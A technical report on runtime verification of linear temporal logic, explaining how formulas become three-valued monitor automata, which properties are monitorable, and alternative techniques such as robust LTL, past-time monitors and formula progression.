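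Amjad and colleagues prove that these sets yield exactly the verdicts of LTL3. They also show that removing the finite traces from the sets leaves the ordinary meaning of the formula, and that the infinite traces alone determine which prefixes belong. They therefore regard LTL3 as another presentation of LTL rather than a separate logic. RV-LTL is harder to fit into this scheme, and although they believe a version with four sets per formula would work, they have not constructed it.

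Bauer and colleagues were thus right about verdicts, but their claim was too broad as a statement about semantics in general. The reply does not reduce the computation that monitoring requires. The sets are usually infinite, so a monitor cannot store them as lists, and the extra step for disjunction still requires checking all infinite continuations of a prefix. Bauer and colleagues perform that check with Büchi automata for the whole formula and its negation.

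## How does a formula become a monitor automaton?

After each snapshot, an LTL3 monitor must determine whether some infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula and whether some infinite continuation violates it. It cannot try the continuations one by one, so Bauer and colleagues compute both answers for each state of an automaton before the system starts. The monitor then only has to follow one transition per snapshot.

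### The six steps

Let φ be the formula.

1. Negate φ, which gives two formulas, φ and ¬φ.
2. Translate each of them into a Büchi automaton. The φ-automaton accepts exactly the infinite traces that satisfy φ, and the ¬φ-automaton accepts exactly those that violate it.
3. In each automaton, mark every state from which at least one accepting run starts.
4. Treat each automaton as a finite automaton, with the same states and transitions but with the marked states as accepting states.
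5. Make both finite automata deterministic by tracking sets of states.
6. Combine the two into one machine whose states are pairs, assign a verdict to each pair, and minimise the machine.

Step 3 is a graph search. Since the automaton has finitely many states, a run can visit accepting states infinitely often only if it keeps returning to one of them. The search therefore marks each state that has a path to an accepting state on a cycle. Tarjan's algorithm for strongly connected components finds all such states in linear time.

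Step 4 replaces infinite words with finite ones, so that step 5 is always possible, as it would not be for Büchi automata.

The output rule for a prefix u is:

- true, if the finite automaton for ¬φ rejects u;
- false, if the finite automaton for φ rejects u;
- inconclusive, if both accept u.

They cannot both reject u, since any infinite continuation of u satisfies either φ or ¬φ.

### Why the verdict is correct and early

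Suppose the finite automaton for φ accepts u. Then some run on u ends in a marked state, and an accepting run on some infinite word σ begins in that state. Joining the two runs gives an accepting run of the Büchi automaton on u followed by σ, so u can be extended to an infinite trace that satisfies φ. Conversely, if u can be extended to such a trace, the Büchi automaton has an accepting run on that trace. The state this run reaches after u is marked, because the rest of the run is accepting. The finite automaton for φ therefore accepts exactly the prefixes that can be extended to a trace satisfying φ, and the same argument applies to ¬φ.

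The output rule is correct because, by definition, a prefix is good when no continuation violates φ and bad when no continuation satisfies φ. Determinising and minimising change neither the accepted prefixes nor the verdicts. The verdict also comes as early as possible. While the monitor outputs "inconclusive", one continuation satisfies φ and another violates it, so a final verdict at that point would be wrong for one of them.

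Kupferman and Vardi had already used sets of states to detect the bad prefixes of safety properties. Detecting good prefixes with the φ-automaton alone would require testing whether the states reachable by a prefix together accept every infinite word, and this test is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic automata. With a second automaton for ¬φ, the monitor only needs to check whether any accepting run remains, which step 3 has already determined.

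### The thread rule, worked through

The negation of φ = ¬spawn U init holds if *init* does not occur up to and including the first *spawn*, or never occurs at all. The φ-automaton has the states s0 (waiting for *init*) and s1 (*init* came in time). The ¬φ-automaton has the states t0 (no *init* so far) and t1 (a thread started too early). Their runs begin in s0 and t0, respectively.

| State | {} | {spawn} | {init} | {spawn, init} |
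|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | s0 | none | s0 or s1 | s1 |
| s1 | s1 | s1 | s1 | s1 |
| t0 | t0 | t0 or t1 | none | none |
| t1 | t1 | t1 | t1 | t1 |

A trace without *init* violates φ even if no thread ever starts, so only s1 is accepting in the φ-automaton, while both states are accepting in the ¬φ-automaton.

Step 3 marks all four states, because s1, t0 and t1 are accepting and have loops, and s0 can reach s1. After step 4, each finite automaton therefore rejects a prefix only when it has no run on that prefix.

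Both automata are nondeterministic, because {init} leads from s0 to two states and {spawn} leads from t0 to two states. Bauer and colleagues call them "already deterministic", but the transition labels in their diagrams overlap on these snapshots. Step 5 therefore tracks sets of states. From {s0}, the snapshot {init} leads to {s0, s1}, and {spawn} leads to the empty set.

Pairing the sets gives five reachable states:

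| Pair | φ part | ¬φ part | {} | {spawn} | {init} | {spawn, init} | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | {s0} | {t0} | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | inconclusive |
| 2 | empty | {t0, t1} | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | false |
| 3 | empty | {t1} | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | false |
| 4 | {s0, s1} | empty | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | true |
| 5 | {s1} | empty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | true |

Minimisation merges states that give the same verdict now and after every possible further input. Pairs 2 and 3 always give "false", and pairs 4 and 5 always give "true", so three states remain. The monitor stays in the inconclusive state as long as the snapshots contain neither proposition. From there, a snapshot with *spawn* but not *init* moves it permanently to "false", and any snapshot with *init* moves it permanently to "true".

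The authors' programs, *LTL3 Tools*, draw this machine from the input "(! spawn) U init", with a yellow state for inconclusive, a red state for false and a green state for true.

The weaker rule init R (¬spawn ∨ init), which allows a hung start-up, leads to the same machine. Its automata can have the same states and transitions as those above, except that s0 becomes accepting and t0 stops being accepting. The marks do not change, because s0 now has an accepting loop and t0 can still reach t1, so the two constructions are identical from step 4 onwards. The formulas differ only on traces in which neither proposition ever occurs, and this difference is lost in the marks.

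### Determinising during the run

Step 5 can produce very large automata. A monitor can avoid building them by keeping the two nondeterministic automata and storing only the set of currently possible states for each. At each snapshot, it replaces each set with the set of all successors. When one set no longer contains a marked state, the monitor gives the corresponding final verdict.

On the trace {}, {init}, for instance, the sets start as {s0} and {t0}, and the first snapshot leaves them unchanged. After the second, they are {s0, s1} and the empty set, so the verdict is true. An automaton with 20 states has about a million subsets, but the current subset fits into 20 bits. However, the monitor does more work at each snapshot than looking up a single transition.

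Bauer and colleagues implemented this version, but their measurements do not show a clear memory saving. On the formulas they tested, the minimised deterministic monitor was always smaller than the two Büchi automata together. Determinising on the fly therefore typically saves memory only if the nondeterministic automata are minimised first. An implementation could also build the Büchi automata during the run, but it would then have to search for accepting runs while the system waits. Bauer and colleagues also reject alternating automata, a more compact kind in which several runs may have to succeed at once. For these, finding the states with accepting runs is PSPACE-complete, which they consider too much computation at runtime.

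### Other logics and system models

Only the first steps depend on the logic, so later work reuses the rest. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) calls the procedure canonical and implements it in Python on top of Spot, where checking time grows linearly with trace length. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) applies it to a logic for concurrent runs, in which the order of independent actions does not affect the verdict. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* uses a robust semantics with five truth values on infinite traces, so its construction starts from five Büchi automata instead of two. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) pair two deterministic machines and apply the same output rule to monitor what an agent can know from its observations.

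The predictive semantics, which is limited to continuations that a model of the system allows, needs an extra step between steps 2 and 3. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) combines each of the two Büchi automata with an automaton for the model. For the deadlocked start-up, the combined φ-automaton has no accepting run left, so the output rule gives "false". The tool also checks during the run whether the system still conforms to the model.

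### One automaton is enough for finite traces

For LTLf, the construction needs neither Büchi automata nor a second automaton for the negation. Every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the completed traces satisfying it. The current state shows whether the formula holds if the run ends now, and the states reachable from it show whether that can change. Winkler and colleagues describe the usual labelling:

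| Current state | Reachable states | Label |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | all accepting | permanently satisfied |
| accepting | some not accepting | currently satisfied |
| not accepting | some accepting | currently violated |
| not accepting | none accepting | permanently violated |

Two backward searches compute all the labels, one from the accepting states and one from the others.

Their example is X_w G a ∧ F b, which requires a at every position after the first and b at least once. The automaton has four states:

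- A is the start state. The first snapshot leads to B if it contains b and to C if it does not, whether or not it contains a.
- C means that b has not occurred yet. A snapshot with both a and b leads to B, one with a alone stays in C, and one without a leads to D.
- B means that b has occurred and a has not been missing where the formula requires it. A snapshot with a stays in B, and one without a leads to D.
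- D means that a was missing after the first position. No transition leaves D.

Only B is accepting. It is labelled "currently satisfied" because the run could end there successfully but could also continue to D. A and C can both reach B, so they are "currently violated", and D is "permanently violated". On the trace {a}, {a}, {a, b}, the automaton moves from A to C, stays in C and then moves to B. A and C have the same label but must remain separate, because A allows the next snapshot to lack a, but C does not.

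No state in this automaton is permanently satisfied, because `a` can always become false later. In the automaton for `F b` alone, the state after the first `b` is permanently satisfied, because every state reachable from it is accepting.

Building the deterministic automaton takes much more computation than labelling it. For large formulas the construction can fail, so Winkler and colleagues also study a method that doesn't build the automaton in advance.

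### Reporting a violation only when the trace explains it

Another family of monitors breaks the formula into obligations and passes them from one snapshot to the next. These monitors follow the tableau method, a standard way of testing whether a formula is satisfiable. They detect only informative prefixes, so they can miss violations that the LTL3 monitor reports at once, or report them later.

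Kupferman and Vardi define these prefixes by a kind of bookkeeping. Write the negation of the formula in negation normal form and enter it as an obligation at position 0. The rules for obligations are:

- A proposition or a negated proposition must be true at its position.
- A conjunction adds both of its parts at the same position, and a disjunction adds one of them.
- X ψ adds ψ at the next position.
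- φ U ψ adds either ψ now, or φ now and φ U ψ again at the next position.
- φ R ψ adds ψ now, together with either φ now or φ R ψ again at the next position.

The prefix is informative if some series of choices leaves no obligation beyond its last snapshot. Every informative prefix is bad, but some bad prefixes are not informative.

Bauer and colleagues show the difference with three equivalent formulas. All three require p at every step, since neither X *false* nor F *false* can ever hold. If p holds in the first snapshot and fails in the second, the trace therefore violates all three.

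| Formula | Its negation | Obligation left after the second snapshot | Violation reported by a tableau monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | F ¬p | none | at once |
| G (p ∨ X *false*) | F (¬p ∧ X *true*) | *true* at the third position | one step late |
| G (p ∨ F *false*) | F (¬p ∧ G *true*) | G *true*, passed on at every step | never |

The obligations in the last two rows are trivial, but the bookkeeping cannot resolve them early. The LTL3 construction gives the same two-state monitor for all three formulas. When p fails, the φ-automaton can move only to states that require *false* to hold later. No accepting run starts from such a state, so step 3 leaves it unmarked and the monitor reports the violation immediately.

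Kupferman and Vardi call a safety formula intentionally safe if all its bad prefixes are informative, as for G p. It is accidentally safe if some are not, but every violating trace eventually has an informative prefix, and pathologically safe if some violating trace never has one. They expect the last two kinds to be rare in practice because such formulas contain redundant parts. That seems right for G (p ∨ F *false*), which nobody would write on purpose. However, late reports can also arise when two reasonable rules conflict. For example, one rule may require a grant at the step after each request, G (r → X g), while another forbids a grant at the step after a maintenance signal, G (m → X ¬g). A snapshot containing both r and m is already a bad prefix for the conjunction, but the tableau monitor can't report the violation until the next snapshot shows which rule the system broke.

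Tableau monitors also have advantages. Kupferman and Vardi adapt the automaton for the negated formula to detect informative prefixes without enlarging it, whereas detecting every bad prefix can require an exponentially larger automaton. Bauer and colleagues concede that a report without an informative prefix may be harder to understand, but they still prefer the earliest possible report. Kupferman and Vardi can test whether a formula is intentionally safe, but they give no algorithm for rewriting one that is not, so the user would have to repair it by hand.

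### Monitors for specifications from practice

In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. To see whether this happens in practice, Bauer and colleagues used a survey by Dwyer and colleagues, who had collected 447 temporal specifications and derived common patterns from them. Typical patterns are precedence (one event always comes before another), response (one event always follows another) and scoping (a condition holds between two events). The survey labels 108 of the specifications as LTL, but only 97 of these were complete and syntactically correct.

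For 54 of the 97 formulas, the generated monitor can reach a final verdict. The monitor's number of states is in the same range as the formula's length, measured in syntax tree nodes. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* later reported running the same tools on the same collection. Of the 54 monitors, 52 had between two and four states, none had more than six, and construction took around 0.1 seconds per formula.

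These results suggest that the worst case is unlikely for single requirements of the kind engineers usually write. They are weaker evidence about long conjunctions of such requirements, and Bauer and colleagues attribute the small sizes to the choice of formulas rather than to their method.

In the second experiment, *LTL3 Tools* also produced a monitor with one state for a formula for which the newer program produced one with eight. The minimal monitor for a formula is unique, so at least one of the results was wrong, because of either a bug or an error in converting the formula between the two input formats. The experimenters left the formula out of their reported results.

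For the other 43 formulas, the monitor has a single state that always outputs "inconclusive". A later passage of Bauer and colleagues' paper gives 44, but only 43 fits the total of 97. Response rules such as G (r → F a) have monitors of this kind, and so does the simpler formula G F p. The Büchi automaton for G F p has a transition for every snapshot, and every state can reach an accepting cycle, so its finite version accepts every prefix. The automaton for the negation, F G ¬p, can stay in its start state for any number of steps before it requires p to be false from then on. That start state is marked, so the finite version of this automaton also accepts every prefix. Every pair in the product is therefore inconclusive, and minimisation merges them all into one state.

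## Which properties are monitorable?

No finite trace can prove or refute the response rule G (r → F a), so its monitor has only one state. Other properties get a verdict on some runs but not on all, and researchers disagree about which of these to call monitorable.

### Ugly prefixes

A prefix is ugly if neither it nor any finite extension of it is good or bad. For G (r → F a), every prefix is ugly, including the empty one. An undecided prefix is not always ugly. For p U q, the prefix {p}, {p}, {p} is undecided, but adding a snapshot with q would make it good, and adding an empty snapshot would make it bad.

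Some properties, such as G F a ∨ X b, have ugly prefixes only on certain runs. If the second snapshot contains b, the prefix is good. If it doesn't, only G F a can still make the formula true, and no finite trace decides G F a. The monitor therefore gives a verdict either at the second snapshot or never.

In a minimal LTL3 monitor, all ugly prefixes lead to a single inconclusive state that the monitor can never leave, so an engineer can find them by inspecting the monitor. For real-time specifications written as nondeterministic timed Büchi automata, Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide monitorability.

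### Competing definitions

In 2006, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks defined a property as monitorable after a prefix if some finite extension of that prefix is good or bad. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) explains this as a test of whether continuing to monitor is useful. For instance, X p ∨ G F p passes the test after any single snapshot, because the next snapshot may contain p.

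A definition for the property alone has to require this either for some prefix or for every prefix. Requiring it for some prefix gives weak monitorability: the property has at least one good or bad prefix. Requiring it for every prefix means that the property has no ugly prefix. Bauer and colleagues use the second definition and attribute it to Pnueli and Zaks. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) think the first is closer to the original intent, since Pnueli and Zaks call a property non-monitorable only if it is monitorable after no prefix. The second is more standard, and this report uses "monitorable" in that sense below unless qualified.

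Aceto and colleagues themselves start from what a monitor guarantees. A monitor accepts or rejects a trace after a finite prefix and can never revoke the verdict. It is

- sound for a property if every trace it accepts satisfies the property and every trace it rejects violates it;
- violation-complete if it rejects every violating trace;
- satisfaction-complete if it accepts every satisfying trace.

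Soundness alone does not make a monitor useful, because a monitor that never gives a verdict is sound for every property. A property is partially monitorable if it has a sound monitor that is also complete for violations or for satisfactions.

A property has a sound and violation-complete monitor exactly when it is a safety property. If P is a safety property, a monitor that rejects at every bad prefix catches every violation. Conversely, suppose a sound monitor rejects every violating trace. It rejects each one after a finite prefix, and the rejection applies to every continuation of that prefix, so the prefix must be bad. By the same argument, a property has a sound and satisfaction-complete monitor exactly when it is a co-safety property.

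The two definitions based on prefixes also correspond to guarantees about monitors. A property is weakly monitorable if some sound monitor reaches a verdict on at least one trace. It has no ugly prefix if some sound monitor can still reach a verdict whatever finite trace it has seen.

### From strict to loose

The formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p shows that a property can have no ugly prefix and still not be partially monitorable. After any undecided prefix, a snapshot with r makes the prefix good and an empty snapshot makes it bad. But if q alone holds forever, the run violates the formula without ever having a bad prefix, because r could still occur later. If p alone holds forever, the run satisfies the formula without ever having a good prefix. The formula is therefore neither a safety nor a co-safety property.

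The shorter formula (p ∨ q) U r has the same three-state monitor. The monitor reports every satisfaction of the shorter formula, but for the longer formula it misses the run in which p holds forever. It is therefore impossible to tell from the monitor alone whether it is complete.

The longer formula is a disjunction of a co-safety and a safety property. Manna and Pnueli call all Boolean combinations of safety and co-safety properties obligation properties, and Amjad and colleagues prove that no obligation property has an ugly prefix. Some properties outside this class also have no ugly prefixes. One example is G F a ∨ F c, because adding a snapshot with c makes any prefix good. This formula is not an obligation property, because on traces without c it reduces to G F a, which has only ugly prefixes and so cannot be an obligation property.

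For infinite traces, the requirements run from strict to loose as follows. Each example fails all the requirements above its own row.

| Requirement | What a sound monitor can guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| every trace has a good or a bad prefix | it reports every satisfaction and every violation | X p |
| safety or co-safety | it reports every violation, or every satisfaction | G p, F q |
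| obligation property | a verdict always remains possible | ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p |
| no ugly prefix | a verdict always remains possible | G F a ∨ F c |
| some good or bad prefix | it reaches a verdict on at least one trace | G F a ∨ X b |
| none | it never gives a wrong verdict | G (r → F a) |

These differences can also be stated topologically. The traces that have neither a good nor a bad prefix make up the boundary of the property in the space of traces. A prefix is ugly if all its infinite continuations lie in the boundary. A property is weakly monitorable if the boundary is not the whole space, and monitorable if the boundary contains no complete neighbourhood. Amjad and colleagues credit this characterization of monitorability to Diekert and Leucker. If the boundary is empty, the property meets the strictest requirement in the table.

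### Combining requirements

Specifications are usually conjunctions of requirements. Under the definition that forbids ugly prefixes, a conjunction of monitorable requirements is also monitorable. If P and Q have no ugly prefixes, then any prefix w has an extension u that is good or bad for P. If u is bad for P, it is also bad for P ∧ Q. If u is good for P, it has an extension v that is good or bad for Q. If v is bad for Q, it is bad for P ∧ Q. If v is good for Q, it is good for P ∧ Q, because every extension of u is also good for P. So w is not ugly for P ∧ Q.

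Negation only exchanges good and bad prefixes, so it also preserves monitorability. Disjunction does too, because it can be expressed with negation and conjunction. An infinite conjunction of monitorable properties may not be monitorable. For example, "at least i snapshots contain a" is a co-safety property for every number i, but the conjunction of all these properties is the property that a occurs infinitely often, which is not monitorable.

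Weak monitorability survives negation but not conjunction. Amjad and colleagues use the formulas

G F b ∨ X a  and  G F b ∨ X ¬a.

Two requirements that each have a useful monitor can have a conjunction for which no monitor ever reaches a verdict. The formula X a ∨ G F b has a good prefix when the second snapshot contains a, and X ¬a ∨ G F b has one when it does not. Since X a and X ¬a cannot both hold, the conjunction of the two formulas is equivalent to G F b, which no prefix decides. Conversely, G p is monitorable even though it is the conjunction of two liveness properties that no prefix decides.

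### The dispute over the definition

Aceto and colleagues write that frequently cited definitions of monitorability contain "serious errors". Their evidence concerns *What can you verify and enforce at runtime?* (2012) by Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, not the definition used by Bauer and colleagues. Falcone and colleagues count a property as monitorable if finite traces that satisfy it never get the same verdict as finite traces that violate it. They claim that the monitorable properties are then exactly the safety properties, the co-safety properties or the union of both, depending on the available verdicts.

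The condition compares satisfying finite traces with violating ones, so it holds trivially if all finite traces are of the same kind. No finite trace contains infinitely many successes, so "success occurs infinitely often" counts as monitorable, although it is neither a safety nor a co-safety property. "The trace is finite" also counts as monitorable, because every finite trace satisfies it. A lemma in the 2012 paper wrongly treats all such properties as safety or co-safety properties. The criticism, which Amjad and colleagues repeat, is correct, but it refutes only an equivalence claimed in one paper, and the definitions based on ugly prefixes don't depend on that equivalence.

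The remaining disagreement is about what users should be able to expect from a monitor. Consider a system for which failure must never occur and success must eventually come, G ¬failure ∧ F success. This property has no ugly prefix, because a failure can always still occur and make the prefix bad. But a run with neither a failure nor a success violates the property, and no monitor ever reports it. A monitor cannot report satisfaction either, since a failure may follow any prefix. (Aceto and colleagues' conclusion mentions a monitor that recognises some satisfactions of this property, which seems to be a slip.)

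The best argument for demanding completeness is that if a violation-complete monitor stays silent throughout an infinite run, the run has satisfied the property. Without completeness, silence may mean that the property holds or that the monitor cannot detect the violation. An engineer who takes "monitorable" to mean that the monitor reports every violation would be wrong about a system whose monitor is incomplete.

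However, strictly requiring completeness would exclude the formula, even though its monitor catches every failure. The definition without ugly prefixes includes it. This definition also guarantees that a verdict remains possible for as long as the monitor runs, and it lets engineers combine requirements safely. Its weakness is that the verdict may be possible only in theory. For example, G F a ∨ F c is monitorable because c could occur, even if the program contains no code that produces c.

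A simpler argument for weak monitorability is that it excludes only properties whose monitors can never reach a verdict. A monitor for G F a ∨ X b needs few resources and may confirm the property at the second snapshot, so there is no reason to reject the formula before the run starts.

Aceto and colleagues conclude that monitorability is a spectrum, with more properties counting as monitorable under weaker guarantees, and that tools should state their guarantees explicitly. This approach is more useful than choosing one definition for all purposes, because a user who knows only that a property is "monitorable" can't tell whether a monitor's silence means that no violation has occurred.

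### Runs that may stop

Aceto and colleagues prove their results for traces that may be finite or infinite, and this changes which properties are monitorable. In their setting, only the two trivial properties, which contain all traces or none, have a monitor that is sound and complete for both satisfactions and violations. The empty trace either satisfies or violates the property, so a complete monitor has to give a verdict before the first snapshot. It can't revoke that verdict, so the verdict applies to every trace. If all traces are infinite, X p has a complete monitor, because a second snapshot always arrives.

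Monitorability also depends on which events a system can produce and whether its runs can end. Suppose *a* is the only possible event. On infinite traces, "*a* occurs forever" is trivially true. If the run may stop, no prefix decides the property, because the run could end at any point or continue forever. If the system can also produce *b*, the property becomes monitorable again, since any prefix containing *b* is bad. If all runs are finite and the monitor can observe their end, every property is monitorable, because the monitor can evaluate it on the completed trace.

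### Grading violations

For the 43 specifications in Bauer and colleagues' collection that get a one-state monitor, one remedy is a logic with more truth values. Tabuada and Neider's robust LTL (rLTL) keeps the syntax of LTL but distinguishes five degrees of satisfaction, each written as four bits. For G p, the bits give the truth values of G p, F G p, G F p and F p, in this order:

| Value of G p | Meaning |
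|---|---|
| 1111 | p always holds |
| 0111 | p fails at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0011 | p holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | p holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p never holds |

Implication in rLTL compares the degrees to which its two sides are satisfied. In ordinary LTL, G a → G g holds regardless of g if the assumption a ever fails. In rLTL, if a fails only finitely often, full satisfaction still requires that g fail at most finitely often.

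*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* applies the LTL3 idea to each of the four bits, so a monitor outputs 0, 1 or "?" for each one. In the paper's example, a drone should always be stable. The verdict is ???? before the first snapshot, becomes 0??? if the drone is unstable at take-off, and then becomes 0??1 once the drone has stabilised. An LTL3 monitor would report a violation at take-off and nothing afterwards, because its verdict can change only once during a run. An rLTL verdict can become more precise up to four times.

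All 97 specifications in the collection are monitorable in rLTL, which here means that no prefix leaves all four bits undecided forever. For 76 of them, the rLTL monitor has more distinct outputs than the LTL3 monitor. On the 54 formulas that are monitorable in both logics, rLTL monitors are on average about 1.5 times as large as LTL3 monitors. They took around 2.6 seconds per formula to construct, compared with 0.1 for LTL3, partly because the program repeatedly started a Java virtual machine.

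The figure of 97 out of 97 is less impressive than it sounds, because a formula counts as monitorable if even one bit can be settled. For G (r → F a), the last bit becomes 1 as soon as the implication holds at one position, so a single snapshot without a request settles it, even if the server never answers anything. The other three bits remain undecided forever, including the first, which stands for the original rule. For G F s, the monitor can likewise report only that s has occurred at least once. Robust monitoring is more informative when a safety rule is broken, as in the drone example, where it distinguishes a brief lapse followed by recovery from a lapse with no recovery yet.

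A monitor can never determine the middle bits of G s, because no prefix shows whether the drone will be stable from some point on or infinitely often. The verdicts 0011 and 0001 cannot occur for any formula. Some formulas are still not monitorable in rLTL. For example, G F s is monitorable, but its negation is not, because negation turns every value other than 1111 into 1111, which discards the information in the last bit.

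### Assumptions about the system

Another remedy is to keep the property but consider fewer continuations, as the predictive semantics does with a model of the system. In *Monitorability under assumptions*, Henzinger and Sarac (2020) define an assumption as a limit on the traces the monitor may encounter. It may come from knowledge about the system or its environment, or from another monitor connected to this one. Whether a prefix is good or bad then depends only on the continuations that the assumption allows.

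Suppose a server answers a request within two steps or never answers again. If two steps pass after a request without an answer, the prefix is bad for the response property G (r → F a) under this assumption. Every violation therefore has a bad prefix, so the response property is a safety property relative to the assumption. Henzinger and Sarac prove that any Boolean combination of properties that are safety or co-safety relative to an assumption is monitorable under that assumption.

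Changing the rule to include a two-step deadline would make the monitor raise the alarm at the same moment. The assumption instead adds a claim about the server and leaves the rule as it is. If that claim is false, the answer may arrive at the third step, after the monitor has reported a violation.

Assumptions can also make a property unmonitorable. G F a ∨ F c is monitorable only because c might occur, so if we assume that c never occurs, every prefix is ugly. A monitor built without this assumption would never reach a verdict on such a system either.

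In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, whether a prefix is good, bad or ugly depends on the system model and on what an observer can see of the system. The notes prove that a final verdict is permanent, but only for further observations that the system can produce. The proof doesn't apply if the system model is wrong.

### Verdicts for the decidable part

A monitor can also report whatever verdicts a non-monitorable property allows and stop once no more are possible. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) replaces the property with two approximations. Its safety half has the same bad prefixes, and its guarantee kernel, the largest co-safety property contained in the original, has the same good prefixes. Both are monitorable even if the original property is not.

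Combining their monitors gives six verdicts. Besides the final verdicts "yes" and "no", the monitor can report that both are still possible, that only "yes" is, that only "no" is, or that neither is. It reports the last of these, called "give up", exactly when the prefix is ugly.

Their example is (a ∧ F b) ∨ (c ∧ G F d), for a system that produces one event at a time:

| Events so far | Verdict |
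|---|---|
| none | both verdicts possible |
| b first, or d first | no |
| a first, no b yet | only "yes" possible |
| a first, then b at some point | yes |
| c first | give up |

The procedure uses the same automata as the LTL3 construction. Before combining the deterministic finite automata for φ and ¬φ, it marks the states in each automaton that lead only to accepting states. If the φ-automaton is in a marked state, the monitor can never report a violation. If the ¬φ-automaton is in one, the monitor can never report satisfaction. If both are, neither verdict is possible and the monitor stops monitoring. In tests on more than 100,000 random formulas, checking one event took about 0.001 milliseconds.

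With this method, engineers can keep a property even if some runs lead to an ugly prefix. The monitor for G F a ∨ X b stops without a verdict at the second snapshot if b is missing, and the monitor for G (r → F a) does so before the run begins. For G ¬failure ∧ F success, the verdict is "only 'no' possible" until a failure occurs. The operator can tell from this that the monitor will never confirm the property, but not that a run without success will go unreported.

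Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues pursue a similar idea in *The best a monitor can do* for branching-time properties, which concern all the possible runs of a system rather than a single one. They define optimal monitors that check the best monitorable approximation of a specification from above or below. Ciccone and colleagues show that even a safety property may be unmonitorable if the monitor can follow only one path through a tree of possible runs. For example, suppose the rule is that no path begins with *a*. A monitor that has observed *b* first would have to observe other paths to detect a violation.

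## Can a monitor do without a prebuilt automaton?

The hardest part of LTL3 monitoring is constructing the monitor, which happens before the system starts. For a large formula, the construction may run out of time or memory, leaving the engineer with no monitor. Two other techniques start monitoring immediately. The first uses formulas about the past, whose truth follows from the current snapshot and a few stored bits. After each snapshot, the second rewrites the formula into one that the rest of the run must satisfy.

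### Formulas about the past

In past-time LTL, the weaker version of the thread rule becomes G (spawn → once init), where *once* means "now or earlier". The monitor evaluates spawn → once init at every snapshot and raises an alarm if it is false. The rule has the form G α, the normal form for safety formulas. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) proves that every safety property, including those outside LTL, similarly has the form "always P", where P is a condition on the finite trace so far.

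The past operators have recursive definitions that look back only one step:

| Formula | True at position 0 when | True at a later position i when |
|---|---|---|
| previously φ | φ holds at 0 | φ held at i−1 |
| once φ | φ holds at 0 | φ holds at i, or once φ held at i−1 |
| φ since ψ | ψ holds at 0 | ψ holds at i, or φ holds at i and φ since ψ held at i−1 |

The entry for *previously* at position 0 is a convention. A process may have been running before monitoring starts, so Havelund and Rosu assume that its state did not change before the first snapshot. If *previously* made every proposition false at position 0, a gate would have been neither up nor down before that snapshot.

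Their generator numbers a formula's subformulas so that each has a smaller number than its parts. It then writes a program with two arrays of bits, one for the current snapshot and one for the previous snapshot. At each step the program fills the current array from the highest number down, so it evaluates each subformula after its parts. It then tests the bit for the whole formula and copies the current array over the previous one. The program carries one bit per subformula from each step to the next. For a formula with m+1 subformulas, the two arrays take 2(m+1) bits in total, and checking n snapshots takes time proportional to n·m.

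Havelund and Rosu then reduce the stored bits to one per temporal operator, because the program can recompute everything else from the current snapshot. For the thread rule, a single bit remains, which records whether *init* has occurred. On the trace {}, {spawn}, {init}, {spawn}, the values are:

| Position | Snapshot | Stored bit | once init | spawn → once init |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | none yet | 0 | 1 |
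| 1 | {spawn} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | {init} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | {spawn} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The monitor raises the alarm at position 1. The formula is true again at positions 2 and 3, because the monitor re-evaluates it at every step, but the run has still broken the rule. If the monitor keeps running, whoever reads its output has to remember the alarm. The published program tests the result only from the second snapshot on, so it would miss a thread that starts in the first one. An extra test after initialisation fixes this.

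Such a program can distinguish 2^k situations with k stored bits, whereas an automaton might need 2^k states. The program spends most of its running time evaluating the propositions, which can be slow if, for example, one of them requires checking that a long list is sorted. Havelund and Rosu therefore compile the Boolean part into nested conditionals that evaluate only the propositions they need. Once *init* has occurred, a thread monitor of this kind can skip both propositions.

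The recursion does not look ahead, so a past-time monitor reports the conflict between the grant rule and the maintenance rule only at the step after both signals arrive, as late as a tableau monitor does.

The same method handles future-time formulas only if it reads the trace backwards, because the value of F φ at one position depends on its value at the next. Roşu and Havelund describe such an algorithm in *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification*. Its running time is linear in both the length of the trace and the size of the formula, but it must start from the last snapshot, so it can check only a stored log, not a running system.

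### Rewriting the formula

Progression works forwards through the trace, replacing a future-time formula after each snapshot w with the condition that the rest of the trace must satisfy. Bacchus and Kabanza used the technique in planning, and Winkler and colleagues adapt it to LTLf. The formula must be in negation normal form. In the rules below, φ⁺ is the result of progressing φ through w.

| Formula | Result if the run continues | Result if the run ends at w |
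|---|---|---|
| p | true if w contains p, otherwise false | the same |
| ¬p | false if w contains p, otherwise true | the same |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ⁺ ∧ ψ⁺ | the same |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ⁺ ∨ ψ⁺ | the same |
| X φ | φ | false |
| X_w φ | φ | true |
| φ U ψ | ψ⁺ ∨ (φ⁺ ∧ (φ U ψ)) | ψ⁺ |
| φ R ψ | ψ⁺ ∧ (φ⁺ ∨ (φ R ψ)) | ψ⁺ |

It follows that F φ becomes φ⁺ ∨ F φ while the run continues, and G φ becomes φ⁺ ∧ G φ. (Winkler and colleagues print the rule for R with φ and ψ exchanged, which would turn G a into *false* at the first step. Their worked example uses the correct version.)

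At each snapshot the monitor progresses the formula twice, once as if the run ends there and once as if it continues. The first result is true or false and shows whether the trace so far satisfies the formula. The second is the remainder, which the monitor keeps for the next step. A satisfiability checker then determines whether the true-or-false result can still change. If the trace so far satisfies the formula, the checker tests whether some continuation violates the remainder. Otherwise, it tests whether some continuation satisfies the remainder.

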